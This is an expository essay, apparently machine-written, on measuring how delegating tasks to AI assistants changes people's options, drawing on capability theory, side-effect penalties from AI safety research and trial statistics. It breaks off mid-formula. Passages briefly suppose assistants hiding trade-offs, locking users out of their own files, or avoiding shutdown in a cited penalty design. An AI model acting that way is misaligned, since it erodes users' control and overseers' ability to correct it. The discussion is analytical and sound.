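# Estimating which options a person keeps or loses after delegating a task to an AI assistant

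## What it means to keep or lose an option when a task is delegated

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as drafting a letter, booking a journey or building a spreadsheet. Delegation means having the assistant do all or part of a task that the person would otherwise do or leave undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, stresses that the person hands over some authority and responsibility along with the work. Once the task is finished, the person has the result, and the range of things they could do next has often grown or shrunk.

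An option is something a person could bring about if they tried. A person's option set is all the options they have at a given moment, within a stated time limit and with stated help. Changing the time limit or the help can change the set. Most adults could learn to build a financial forecast with a year and a patient tutor, but far fewer could learn to do it alone by Friday. The question is how to estimate the effect of delegating a task on the option set.

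Suppose the manager of a small charity needs a budget model for the coming year, meaning a spreadsheet that projects income and spending and recalculates when someone changes a figure. Building one used to take her two weeks. An assistant produces one in an afternoon, the trustees approve it, and she is delighted. In March a funder pulls out, and she needs to remove that grant from the model to see how long the reserves will last, and to explain to the trustees where the staffing figure came from. If she could always do this with her own spreadsheets but cannot do it with the new one, she has lost something. A manager who could never have built a model may have gained a great deal from the assistant's work, even though the approved budget looks identical in both cases.

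### Finished tasks and satisfied users

A user can lose options by delegating a task even when the assistant does the job and the user likes the result. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for assistants that serve a person over repeated interactions, lists ways a completed task can still leave the user worse off: the assistant may have hidden a trade-off, made a weighty decision hard to reverse, or done the user's reasoning for them. Some evidence suggests that current models tend to do such things. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the tested models scored relatively low on measures of user agency and cognition, including one that checks whether a model intrudes on the user's own planning. However, those scores describe how models behave when reached through their programming interfaces, not what any user could do a month later.

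Users can approve of conversations that might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this potential in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they had already come to regret it. The study did not measure option sets (its definition concerns what happens to a person and explicitly sets capacities aside), so the result bears on delegation only indirectly. It is still a good reason not to treat approval as a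 measure of which options a person keeps or loses.

People's own sense of being more capable is better evidence, but it has the same weakness. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home or office visits. Participants most commonly reported that AI had expanded what they could do and what futures seemed open to them. One business owner kept that view even after a chatbot promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not lead to material effects or lasting capacity. Their sample also left out people who had tried AI and given up, since all the participants already used it daily.

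In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) gave the general reason for distrusting contentment as a measure. A disabled man who has accepted his condition and takes pleasure in small things may score well on any scale of happiness, even though he still cannot move about freely.

### The starving person and the fasting person

Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who have not eaten. One has no food, and the other has plenty of food but is keeping a religious fast. Their bodies may be in the same state, and a survey of what people had eaten would record them identically. They differ only in that the second person could have eaten.

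Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, traces the contrast to Sen's earlier lecture *Equality of What?*. The 1987 version adds notation, in which x/S means choosing x from the set of alternatives S. If S shrinks to a set T that still contains x, the person can still do x, but x/S has become x/T, which Sen treats as a different achievement. For example, if a fasting person's larder is emptied, they are now starving, even though what they eat hasn't changed. Sen calls losing the chance to eat a substantive loss even for someone who had no intention of eating.

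Sen argues that standard consumer theory conflates how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom matters to their well-being. The theory values a set of affordable purchases by the best item in it, so removing every other item leaves the consumer exactly as well off. But even someone who thinks unchosen options are worthless has to agree that removing them leaves fewer options. An estimate of how delegation changes a person's options can therefore be correct even if nobody minds the change.

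Unchosen options also matter because the best choice today may not be the best choice in March, a practical reason that a hard-nosed economist could accept. The charity manager wanted to remove that grant from her budget only after the funder withdrew.

### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

Sen developed a vocabulary for this idea that became known as the capability approach. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, travelling or holding a job. A capability set, Sen's version of an option set, is the collection of combinations of functionings that the person could choose among. According to *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, the approach's distinctive claim is that functionings alone are a misleading guide to how well a life is going.

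Options need to be considered in combination, because a person may be able to do either of two things but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the case of a poor single parent who could either take a job with long hours or stay at home and look after the children. Counting these options separately would suggest that the parent could have both. Similarly, the charity manager might have time this month to learn how her budget model works or to plan the summer programme, but not both.

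What a person can do with something they own depends on the conversion factor, which is how well they can turn a resource into a functioning. A bicycle, the stock example, gives a good deal of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child and almost none to someone who never learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these factors into personal ones such as health and skill, social ones such as whether local custom lets women cycle, and environmental ones such as decent roads. A finished spreadsheet is a resource in this sense, and two managers with identical copies may be able to do very different things with them.

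London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put the whole arrangement into a formula meant for assessing AI systems:

Q = { b in B : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F }

Here b is a bundle of functionings, and B is the set of all bundles relevant to some plausible plan of life. X is the set of resource bundles the person can obtain, and x is one of them. The variable s describes the society they live in, and c describes their own characteristics, including skills. F is the set of ways the person can use resources, and f is one of them. Q is everything the person could do or be. An AI system counts as a resource, and so does knowing how to use it.

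At the moment of choosing, s and c are fixed, but they change over longer periods. London and Heidari note that practice at reading a second language eventually becomes a skill, and so a part of c. Delegation can therefore enlarge X this afternoon while removing the practice that would have improved or maintained c over the year. Their model covers only the time of the interaction and omits this slower process, so anyone using it to study delegation has to apply it at more than one point in time.

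### Existing on paper, working in practice, being known

"She has the option" can mean at least three things. An option exists formally if no rule forbids it, and effectively if the person would succeed if they tried. A citizen who has the right to vote but no car, and whose polling station is 200 kilometres away, has the option to vote formally but not effectively. An option is known if the person is aware of having it.

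The charity's spreadsheet illustrates all three senses. If the licence allows the manager to edit everything, she has a formal option to change the assumptions about energy prices. That option is effective if she can also find the right cells and alter them without breaking the totals. If the assistant has added a sheet for comparing scenarios that she could easily use but has never noticed, she has an effective option that is not a known one. The reverse also happens, as when someone is sure they can undo a change and discovers that they cannot.

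Writers on capability disagree about what counts as having an option. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen’s capability approach operational*, allows the capability set to mean either the alternatives objectively available to a person or those the person can make full use of. London and Heidari treat information as a resource, which suggests that telling somebody about an opportunity can enlarge what they are able to do. An estimate can use any of these senses if it does so consistently, since walking a person through the hidden scenario sheet would add an option under one sense and none under another.

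### Where delegation changes options

The options a person keeps or loses are easiest to see in the product of the task. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the characteristics of a delegated task and contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Reversible results also vary in how hard they are to change. If an assistant designs a wedding invitation and hands over an editable file, the couple can correct the time of the ceremony themselves. With a flat image, they have to start again or ask the assistant. Keeping the right to accept or reject the product is not enough, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) observes, because the final say over using something an AI has made does not by itself amount to control over what it does. For example, a manager may be able to reject a whole budget model but not change one line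 of it.

Delegation also affects a person's knowledge, skill and willingness to try. Someone learning Portuguese who has an assistant write every message to the in-laws sends better messages but gets less practice. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), it is still an open empirical question whether less practice of this kind causes lasting loss of skill, and in whom. Losing a skill also does not always mean losing an option. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars and acquires GPS. The navigator can still get home, but only where the receiver works, which is why the definition of an option set should include the stated help. Delegating to AI can also increase a person's knowledge. A father in Singapore told Beacock and colleagues that he had not known what to ask about support for his autistic son, and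 that with AI he could now test whether clinicians were worth their expertise.

Strictly, a person too discouraged to attempt something still has the option if they would succeed on trying. But Dagsvik wants the choice set to reflect a person's willingness to take up opportunities as well as their ability, and in practice an option nobody dares to try is hard to tell from a missing one. It seems best to record willingness separately from ability.

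Access covers accounts, permissions and dependence on one supplier. Suppose an assistant books a family's flights through its own company's account. The tickets are valid and the price is good, but when a child falls ill, the airline will deal only with the account holder, so the family has to wait for the assistant company to answer. The family has lost no skill, but it now needs a third party to change a flight. People tend not to notice a loss of access until they want to leave or the supplier raises its price. Delegation can also widen access, for instance when an assistant helps a tenant set up an online council account that the tenant had tried and failed to open alone.

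Finally, delegation can affect attention, meaning which alternatives come to mind. A person who asks for somewhere to hold a birthday dinner and receives one name will probably book it. The other restaurants would still take the reservation, so on the effective reading the person has lost no options. But their consideration set, the options they actually think about when choosing, has narrowed. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that this narrowing is built into the format, because chatbots commonly give a single response where a search engine would return a list of pages. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because few people read a long list of results, and the one name may be a place the person would never have found otherwise.

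Delegating a task can give a person some options and remove others. The charity manager may gain a model she can examine in ways she couldn't examine her old one, but come to need a subscription to open it.

### Options gained, and options given up on purpose

Delegation also creates options, often by freeing time. A young woman in Singapore who works in budgeting told Beacock and colleagues that AI lets her take two-hour lunches with coworkers instead of hurrying back to her desk. A German flight attendant in her forties used AI to get past a gap in her skills and began making music. If the charity manager saves two weeks, she can spend them visiting donors, and the estimate should count that option as much as any formula she cannot follow.

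People also give up options by choice, and may be right to. Silva-Leander's paper opens with Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. London and Heidari hold that an interaction that reduces someone's real freedom need not be wrong if the person stays above a basic minimum and gets some offsetting benefit. It may still be wrong, in their view, if it interferes with life plans the person has thought through and values. A manager has lost an option but has no complaint if she has always hated spreadsheets, understands that she will depend on the assistant, and prefers working with donors.

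Another manager might want to keep the task even if the assistant does it better. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued some activities for the experience of taking part. Counting what someone can still do after delegating will miss the loss of that experience. For example, a cook whose dinners now arrive ready-made can still cook but no longer has the experience of cooking them.

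### The order of an estimate

Estimating whether a person has fewer options requires first choosing whether to compare their options with those they had at an earlier time or with those they would have had if something else had happened. The next step is to identify the options, which is difficult because unchosen options leave no direct trace in behaviour. Silva-Leander wrote in 2011 that practitioners had yet to measure a single capability set, more than three decades after Sen proposed the idea. He adds that an outside observer can never list every option because people invent new things to do.

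The next step is to score the options, which takes more than counting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* remarks that the chance to buy a tenth brand of washing powder hardly compares with the chance to vote. The options then have to be measured, either with real people or with an easier substitute. The last step is to decide what the result may be used for. A rough figure might be good enough to warn the charity manager that she cannot edit her own budget, but not nearly good enough to train the assistant that built the budget.

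## Choosing the comparison: before, after and what would have happened otherwise

To say that delegation has given or cost someone an option is to compare two situations. The comparison starts from a list of candidate goals, which are things the person might want to bring about. Each goal has an attainment probability, meaning the chance that the person would reach it if they pursued it. Write P(g, S) for the attainment probability of goal g in situation S. The effect of delegation on that goal is then

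change in g = P(g, after delegating) − P(g, baseline)

where the baseline is the situation chosen for comparison. A probability is more useful here than a yes or no, because many options are shaky. The charity manager might be able to repair a broken formula on a good day and not on a bad one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a similar quantity in designing an AI system that would preserve people's power to reach their goals, except that in their version a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach.

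Both probabilities have to refer to the same goal and the same time limit, but the help available can differ between them.

### Four situations for the charity manager

Suppose the manager might want to do eight things with a budget model. She has one working day for each, except building a similar model, for which she has one week instead of the two it used to take her. The table gives made-up probabilities that she would succeed at each within that time in four situations.

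| Goal | Before the task | After building it herself | After delegating, assistant gone | After delegating, assistant still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the forecast | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change an assumption | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Add an income source | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Fix an error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Explain it to the board | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hand it over to a colleague | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
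| Switch to other software | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Build a similar model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Before the task she has no current model, so she would have to improvise most of these things from last year's notes. Switching software is easy because she has hardly anything to move. The sum is the number of goals she could expect to reach if she tried each one separately. It weights all eight goals equally, which is crude but good enough to show the problem.

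If she no longer has the assistant, the invented sum is 1.7 higher than before the task and 2.8 lower than if she had built the model herself. Someone could honestly report either figure as the effect of delegation. If she still has the assistant, the sum is 0.3 higher than if she had built the model herself, but she is still slightly worse at explaining the budget to the board, because the trustees put their questions to her.

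A sum can also hide a loss. The 1.7 combines gains totalling 2.3 with a drop of 0.6 in her chance of switching software, which fell because the assistant used features that only one program has. If the charity's licence for that program is about to expire, the drop may matter more to her than all the gains.

The gap between the last two columns resembles a distinction that Salomon, Perkins and Globerson drew for computers in general in *Partners in Cognition*. Effects with a technology occur while a person works with it, and effects of a technology are the cognitive changes that remain when the person works without it. The match is not exact, because the manager keeps the spreadsheet after the assistant has gone, and she would lose her ability to read the forecast if she lost the file. Her ability to build a similar model depends much more on what she knows, and her chance of doing so is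 0.3 both before the task and after delegating it. An estimate of what she learned would have to measure what she can do without either the assistant or the spreadsheet.

Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person works with the technology. If a manager asked about every formula as the assistant wrote it, her outcome might be much closer to the one in the column for doing the work herself.

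### What the manager would have done otherwise

Doing the task oneself is the right baseline only if the person would otherwise have done it. The manager used to build these models herself, but people also delegate tasks they would otherwise have left undone. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and small repairs. Comparing such a dashboard with one the engineer built by hand would count skills the engineer was never going to acquire as losses from delegation.

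These are guesses by early adopters at an AI company, so the proportion may be quite different for charity managers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* does have wording worth copying, though. It asked about work that "no one would have done" otherwise, which is narrower than work the respondent would not have done. If the charity's treasurer would otherwise have built the model, the manager would have had a finished budget, little new skill and a colleague to ask about it, a baseline that isn't in any column of the table.

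When the alternative is uncertain, an estimator can weight the possibilities. Let q be the probability that the manager would have built the model herself, and suppose that otherwise she would have gone without. If going without leaves her roughly where she was before the task, the invented figures give a baseline sum of

6.8q + 2.3(1 − q) = 2.3 + 4.5q

With the assistant gone, her sum is 4.0, which exceeds this baseline only if q is below about 0.38. So delegation leaves a manager with more options if she would probably have managed without a model, and fewer if she would probably have built one.

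People who don't use one assistant increasingly use another instead. A developer who wants to improve an assistant may learn most by comparing two ways of doing the same job, such as delivering the budget with or without notes on each formula. The manager's own alternatives then matter much less, because they are the same in both cases.

### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers in AI safety faced a similar choice when they tried to stop artificial agents from doing needless damage. An agent here is a program that learns to act so as to collect reward. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty:

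total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds divided into squares.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, even though the meal has nothing to do with its task. For the manager, this baseline is the column headed "Before the task". Using it wrongly attributes to delegation anything else that changes in the meantime. If she takes a spreadsheet course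 that month, her new skills look like a benefit of the assistant, and if the software company doubles its price, the lost access looks like harm done by the assistant. The baseline also leaves out whatever she would have learned by doing the work herself.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent does not interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent completes its task and then undoes the result. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An assistant penalised for any difference from inaction could similarly deliver the budget and then lock the sheet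 that had given the manager new abilities.

Inaction is also hard to define when the environment includes a person who reacts. A gridworld agent can stand still while the belt moves. If the charity's assistant does nothing, the manager may build the model, ask the treasurer or give up, so the baseline's accuracy depends on how well we predict what she would do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not that outcome is good, and leaves the choice of a default to future work.

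*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Because some effects take time to appear, the method has to predict what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. In gridworld experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, this baseline avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem when combined with a suitable measure of distance.

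Comparing each step with stopping at that point suits delegation badly, though. By the twentieth step of building a budget model, the manager has half a spreadsheet that somebody else designed. Stopping there would leave her worse off than carrying on, so every later step looks harmless or helpful, and what she missed by not building the model herself is never counted. The calculation could include that loss at the first step, by predicting that she would have built the model if the assistant had declined. But then the assistant incurs the whole penalty at the start and can't reduce it later. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same problem with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens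 the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close it. Similarly, the assistant would have no incentive to write the manager a guide to the formulas.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing is not always safe, as when the agent is driving a car on a motorway. The same can be true of delegated work. If an assistant runs a charity's payroll, stopping halfway through the month could leave staff unpaid, so almost anything else it does will look good for them when compared with stopping.

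Heitzig and Potham observe that these methods measure which options an action closes off from the agent's own perspective. No choice of baseline fixes this deeper problem. Turner and colleagues, for instance, add up changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions. If only the assistant can edit a budget file, the manager loses the ability to change it, while the assistant's abilities stay intact. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that avoided being switched off would become more able to pursue its goals, and they wanted to discourage that. That reason doesn't apply to the manager, whose gains are welcome, so her gains and losses should be recorded separately.

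For most purposes the best baseline is what the person would have done without the assistant, carried forward to the same date. Like the inaction baseline, it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, but it requires a prediction about what the person would have done. The starting state is still worth recording because it is the only baseline anyone can observe directly for that person.

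### How far ahead to look

The date of the comparison can change the answer as much as the baseline does. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work this out in a mathematical model of someone who faces the same kind of task again and again. The person's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of tasks they delegate. The AI has a fixed skill a on the same scale. Anyone working at skill s makes an expected error of (1 − s)², and the two quantities change over time as follows:

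ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the square brackets of the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from the tasks the person still does, and Δps represents forgetting through lack of practice, where Δ sets the strength of forgetting. In the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and κ sets how quickly. The factors outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

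In their plots, Huang and Vishnoi start with a person whose skill is 0.4 and an AI whose skill is 0.5. The person delegates 30% of tasks, and Δ is 2. Delegation immediately lowers the average error from 0.36 to 0.327. The person's skill also rises, but only 30% as fast as it would without the AI. Soon afterwards, the person is more skilled than before but less skilled than they would have been without the AI, and their work is better than you would expect from either comparison of skill.

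Huang and Vishnoi prove that the improvement in work is temporary for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI. After a finite time, their average performance with the AI stays below what it would have been without it. A person who practises alone keeps improving and eventually overtakes the AI. A person who delegates has practised less, and still hands some tasks to an AI that is now less skilled than they would have been if they had practised alone.

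The long-run outcome depends on where the person starts. If delegation is low enough relative to skill, the person gradually stops delegating, becomes highly skilled anyway, and the shortfall fades. Above a certain threshold, they end up delegating everything, their skill decays, and the shortfall is permanent. Two people who start out nearly identical can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The outcomes diverge because people adjust how much they delegate according to how well it seems to be going. If the fraction of delegated tasks were fixed, there would be only one long-run outcome. A more capable AI lowers the threshold, so more people's skills decay, and it can also lengthen the period in which delegation appears beneficial.

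It is unclear how much of this applies to real users. Huang and Vishnoi call the model stylised and did not fit it to human data, although the split between two outcomes persisted in variants, including one where people learn from the AI's work. The eventual reversal depends heavily on the assumption that anyone practising alone can get as close to perfection as they like. The charity manager makes only one budget a year, and if her skill would level off below the assistant's standard, her budgets might never be better without it. The loss of unassisted skill does not depend on that assumption, and in the model it begins immediately, long before any decline in the quality of the work.

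It therefore makes sense to choose several dates in advance and, for each one, estimate the options with and without the assistant. For the manager, these might be the day the model arrives, the March meeting after a funder has withdrawn, and the start of next year's budget. An estimate made only on the first day would miss most of what she might forget, and one made only a year later would miss the two weeks she gained for visiting donors.

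### Net change and the share of people who lose

A manager cannot both delegate a budget and build it herself from the same starting point, and testing her twice would give her extra practice. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance either to delegate the task or to do it themselves, so that on average the groups differ only in that respect. The difference between their success rates estimates the net change caused by delegating.

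Even this requires people who will accept either condition. In August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on how AI tools affect software developers' productivity. It found that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and concluded that its results were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up. A study of options would similarly miss the people who depend most on an assistant if they refused to go without it.

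*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people took a final test without AI. The average success rate was 0.77 for those who had practised unaided and 0.71 for those who had practised with an AI assistant. These are averages over three problems per person, but suppose they were the proportions of people who pass a single test. If the trial works, the net change is a loss of six percentage points, but it doesn't follow that 6% of people lost the ability to pass.

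To see why, sort people by what would happen to them in each condition:

| | Would pass after assistance | Would fail after assistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass without assistance | Keep | Lose | 0.77 |
| Would fail without assistance | Gain | Neither | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The trial supplies the totals but not the four cells, because each person appears in only one condition. Write L for the share who lose and G for the share who gain. Since Keep + L = 0.77 and Keep + G = 0.71, subtracting gives L − G = 0.06. G cannot be negative, so L is at least 0.06. The people who lose also all belong to the 0.77 who would pass without assistance and to the 0.29 who would fail after it, so L cannot exceed the smaller of those, 0.29. In general, if r is the success rate without assistance and t the rate after it,

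max(0, r − t) ≤ L ≤ min(r, 1 − t)

The share of people who lose by delegating could be as low as 6% or as high as 29%. At 6%, nobody gains, 71% pass whether or not they delegate, and 23% fail either way. At 29%, another 23% gain, 48% pass either way, and nobody fails both times. Almost five times as many people lose in the second case, but a trial of any size would produce the same two success rates in both, 77% without delegating and 71% with it.

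Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow, and warns against calling a change harmless just because its average effect is zero. If half of each group passes, the share who lose could be anything from zero to a half. Assuming that assistance never helps anyone pass later would put L at exactly 0.06, but that assumption would be odd here, since some people may well learn from an assistant's explanations. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) also describes the assumptions needed to pin down the share who benefit as strong and untestable.

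The upper limit also assumes that each person is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. If each person instead has some probability of succeeding, the same averages would arise if everyone's chance fell from 0.77 to 0.71. In that case, nobody would have lost the option entirely.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range. Kallus applies the limits within each group of similar people and then averages the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of participants have used spreadsheets for years, and that their success rate is 0.90 without assistance and 0.85 after it. For the other 20%, the rates are 0.25 and 0.15. The overall rates are still 0.77 and 0.71. At most 15% of the experienced group can have lost the ability, because only 15% of them fail after assistance. At most 25% of the others can have lost it, because only 25% of them could pass without assistance.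 Averaged by group size, these upper limits give 0.17 instead of 0.29, while the lower limit stays at 0.06.

Such a division can be simple. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that the right split into just two groups is enough to reach the best upper limit, or the best lower limit, that people's recorded characteristics allow. Those characteristics have to be measured before the trial, because someone's confidence with spreadsheets after a month of delegating that work may already be a result of the delegation.

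## Finding out a person's options from questions and from choices

Comparing two situations requires a list of goals the person might have. The eight goals in the charity manager example were invented, but a real list needs a source.

### Drawing up the candidate goals

It makes sense to ask the manager, because she knows things an outsider wouldn't guess, such as that her trustees always query the staffing figure and that one funder wants its report in a peculiar format. But people mostly name things they have done before or expect to do soon, so when the budget is new she might not think of a funder pulling out.

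Follow-up requests from similar users can fill some of the gaps. A company that runs an assistant could look at what a few hundred other people asked for in the months after the assistant built them a budget, and turn the common requests into goals. These requests show things people wanted to do, but the records leave out managers who changed their own spreadsheets without trouble and those who gave up, because neither group asked for help.

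Experts can add goals that users rarely foresee. An accountant might point out that the charity may have to show a regulator where a restricted donation went. Dagsvik thinks the members of an expert panel would probably rank functionings differently from one another, so asking several of them separately is worthwhile.

A language model can quickly propose many candidate goals, but it may leave out the same ones every time. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, which studied the brands that models recommend. A list of competitors compiled from the models' own answers would have left out every brand the models never mention, so they started from market data and then added brands that turned up in trial runs. Candidate goals should likewise come from other sources first, with the model's proposals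 added afterward, especially if the same model also does the task. For example, a model that tends to build spreadsheets nobody else can maintain may also fail to list handing the spreadsheet over to a colleague as a goal.

Researchers have to finalize the list of goals before anyone delegates the task, because delegation changes which goals people think of. After the manager sees a sheet for comparing scenarios, she may name that as a goal. If she finds that she can't edit the formulas, she may stop mentioning edits. Researchers who made the list at that point would credit the assistant with the option she gained and overlook the one she lost. They could also, perhaps unintentionally, pick goals that favour the result they hoped for. They should record goals that come up later separately, since discovering something worth doing can be a real benefit.

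The result also depends on how finely the list divides goals. In the invented figures for the manager, delegating and then losing the assistant left her 2.8 goals short of where she would have been if she had built the model herself. But someone might split one goal, such as "change an assumption", into ten goals with the same probabilities as the original, including separate ones for rent, energy prices and pay rises.

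| List | Number of goals | Total shortfall | Average shortfall per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| "Change an assumption" split into ten | 17 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| "Fix an error" split into ten | 17 | 8.2 | 0.48 |

Every row has the same manager and the same spreadsheet. Grouping similar goals and averaging within each group would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to choose the groups.

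Writers on the capability approach have long disagreed about whether to fix a list of capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens, including bodily health, emotions, and "senses, imagination and thought". Sen accepts that a particular study needs a list, but he has refused to endorse one for all purposes. He thinks a list's contents should depend on its purpose and on public discussion.

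A fixed list makes it possible to compare people and does not shrink when they lower their expectations. However, no item on Nussbaum's list would show that a manager can't remove a grant from a spreadsheet. A reasonable compromise would be a few goals for any delegated task, such as changing the result, explaining it, undoing it, passing it on and leaving the supplier, plus others specific to the job. Nussbaum's distinction between two kinds of restriction applies more directly. As Dagsvik explains, she separates restrictions that come from a person's own body and mind from those that family, convention or law impose, and a combined capability is subject to both. For example, the manager can edit her model only if she has both the skill and the licence.

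### Asking people what they can do

Once researchers have a list of goals, the easiest method is to ask people which ones they could reach. The economists Anand, Santos and Smith (2007), in *The measurement of capabilities*, took some questions from existing household surveys and wrote others, which gave them over 60 indicators across many areas of life. They used latent class analysis to sort about 1,000 adults in the United Kingdom into groups with similar patterns of answers. One group had low capabilities in all areas, along with poor health and low income.

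*Measuring welfare* (Anand, Krishnakumar and Tran, 2011) used a Spanish version of the survey, which drew on Nussbaum's list, with 976 adults in five urban areas of Argentina. Some questions concerned options fairly directly, such as whether respondents were free to practise their religion as they wanted. Others concerned what people did or how they felt, such as whether they normally met friends or family for a meal or a drink at least once a month. Someone who could see friends every week but preferred to stay in would give the same answer as someone with no friends to see, so the answer would not show whether a person had declined the option or lacked it, which is the difference between the fasting person and the starving one.

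Health economists use the ICECAP questionnaires to judge treatments and services. The adult version covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Respondents pick from graded statements, such as being able to feel settled and secure in all areas of life, or in many areas. The phrase "able to" is meant to draw their attention to what they could do rather than what they do.

*The Capability Approach: A Critical Review of Its Application in Health Economics* (Karimi, Brazier and Basarir, 2016) leaves open whether people can distinguish what they are able to do from what they actually do, and which of these they report. The wording of some questions gives reason to doubt that they can. For example, a related questionnaire, OCAP-18, asks how often in the past four weeks respondents have been able to enjoy their recreational activities. Respondents who didn't try have little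 evidence besides what they did. OCAP-18 also asks people why they did not do something, which is more promising. A manager who left her budget unchanged all month could say whether she had no reason to change it or had tried and failed.

Karimi and colleagues make a different criticism that would hold even if everyone understood the questions. Asking about each ability separately records the best level a person could reach on each one, but the person may not be able to reach all those levels together. Suppose someone could reach level 3 on one functioning or level 4 on another, but would have to accept a lower level on one to reach the best level on the other. The questionnaire would record 3 and 4 together, a combination outside the person's capability set. Similarly, the manager who has time either to learn her budget model or to plan the summer programme would answer yes to both. Recording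 only the best level also hides gaps below it. Someone who can work 40 hours a week or not at all looks the same as someone who can choose any number of hours up to 40.

Karimi and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, asking for the highest level a person could reach given their earlier answers, though they are unsure how practical this is. It seems manageable with a short list of goals. The manager could say whether she would still have time for the summer programme if she spent the month on the spreadsheet.

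People also adapt to having fewer options. After a year of sending every change to the assistant, the manager may no longer want to make changes herself, and she may sincerely say that she can do everything she needs to. Some question wordings make such answers more likely. For instance, ASCOT, a social care questionnaire, treats capability as whether people can achieve their desired situation, so someone can improve their score by desiring less. It is safer to ask a specific question, such as "Could you remove one grant from this model by tomorrow evening, without the assistant?" It is safer still to ask similar people who did not delegate the same question and compare the answers. A survey can still record only what people believe about their options, so it would miss the scenario sheet that the manager never noticed.

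### Why choices alone cannot reveal options

Choices look like firmer evidence, since a manager who edits her own budget can evidently do so. The difficulty lies with the managers who don't. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, set out a two-stage formula that economists still use:

P(j) = Σ_C P(C) × P(j | C)

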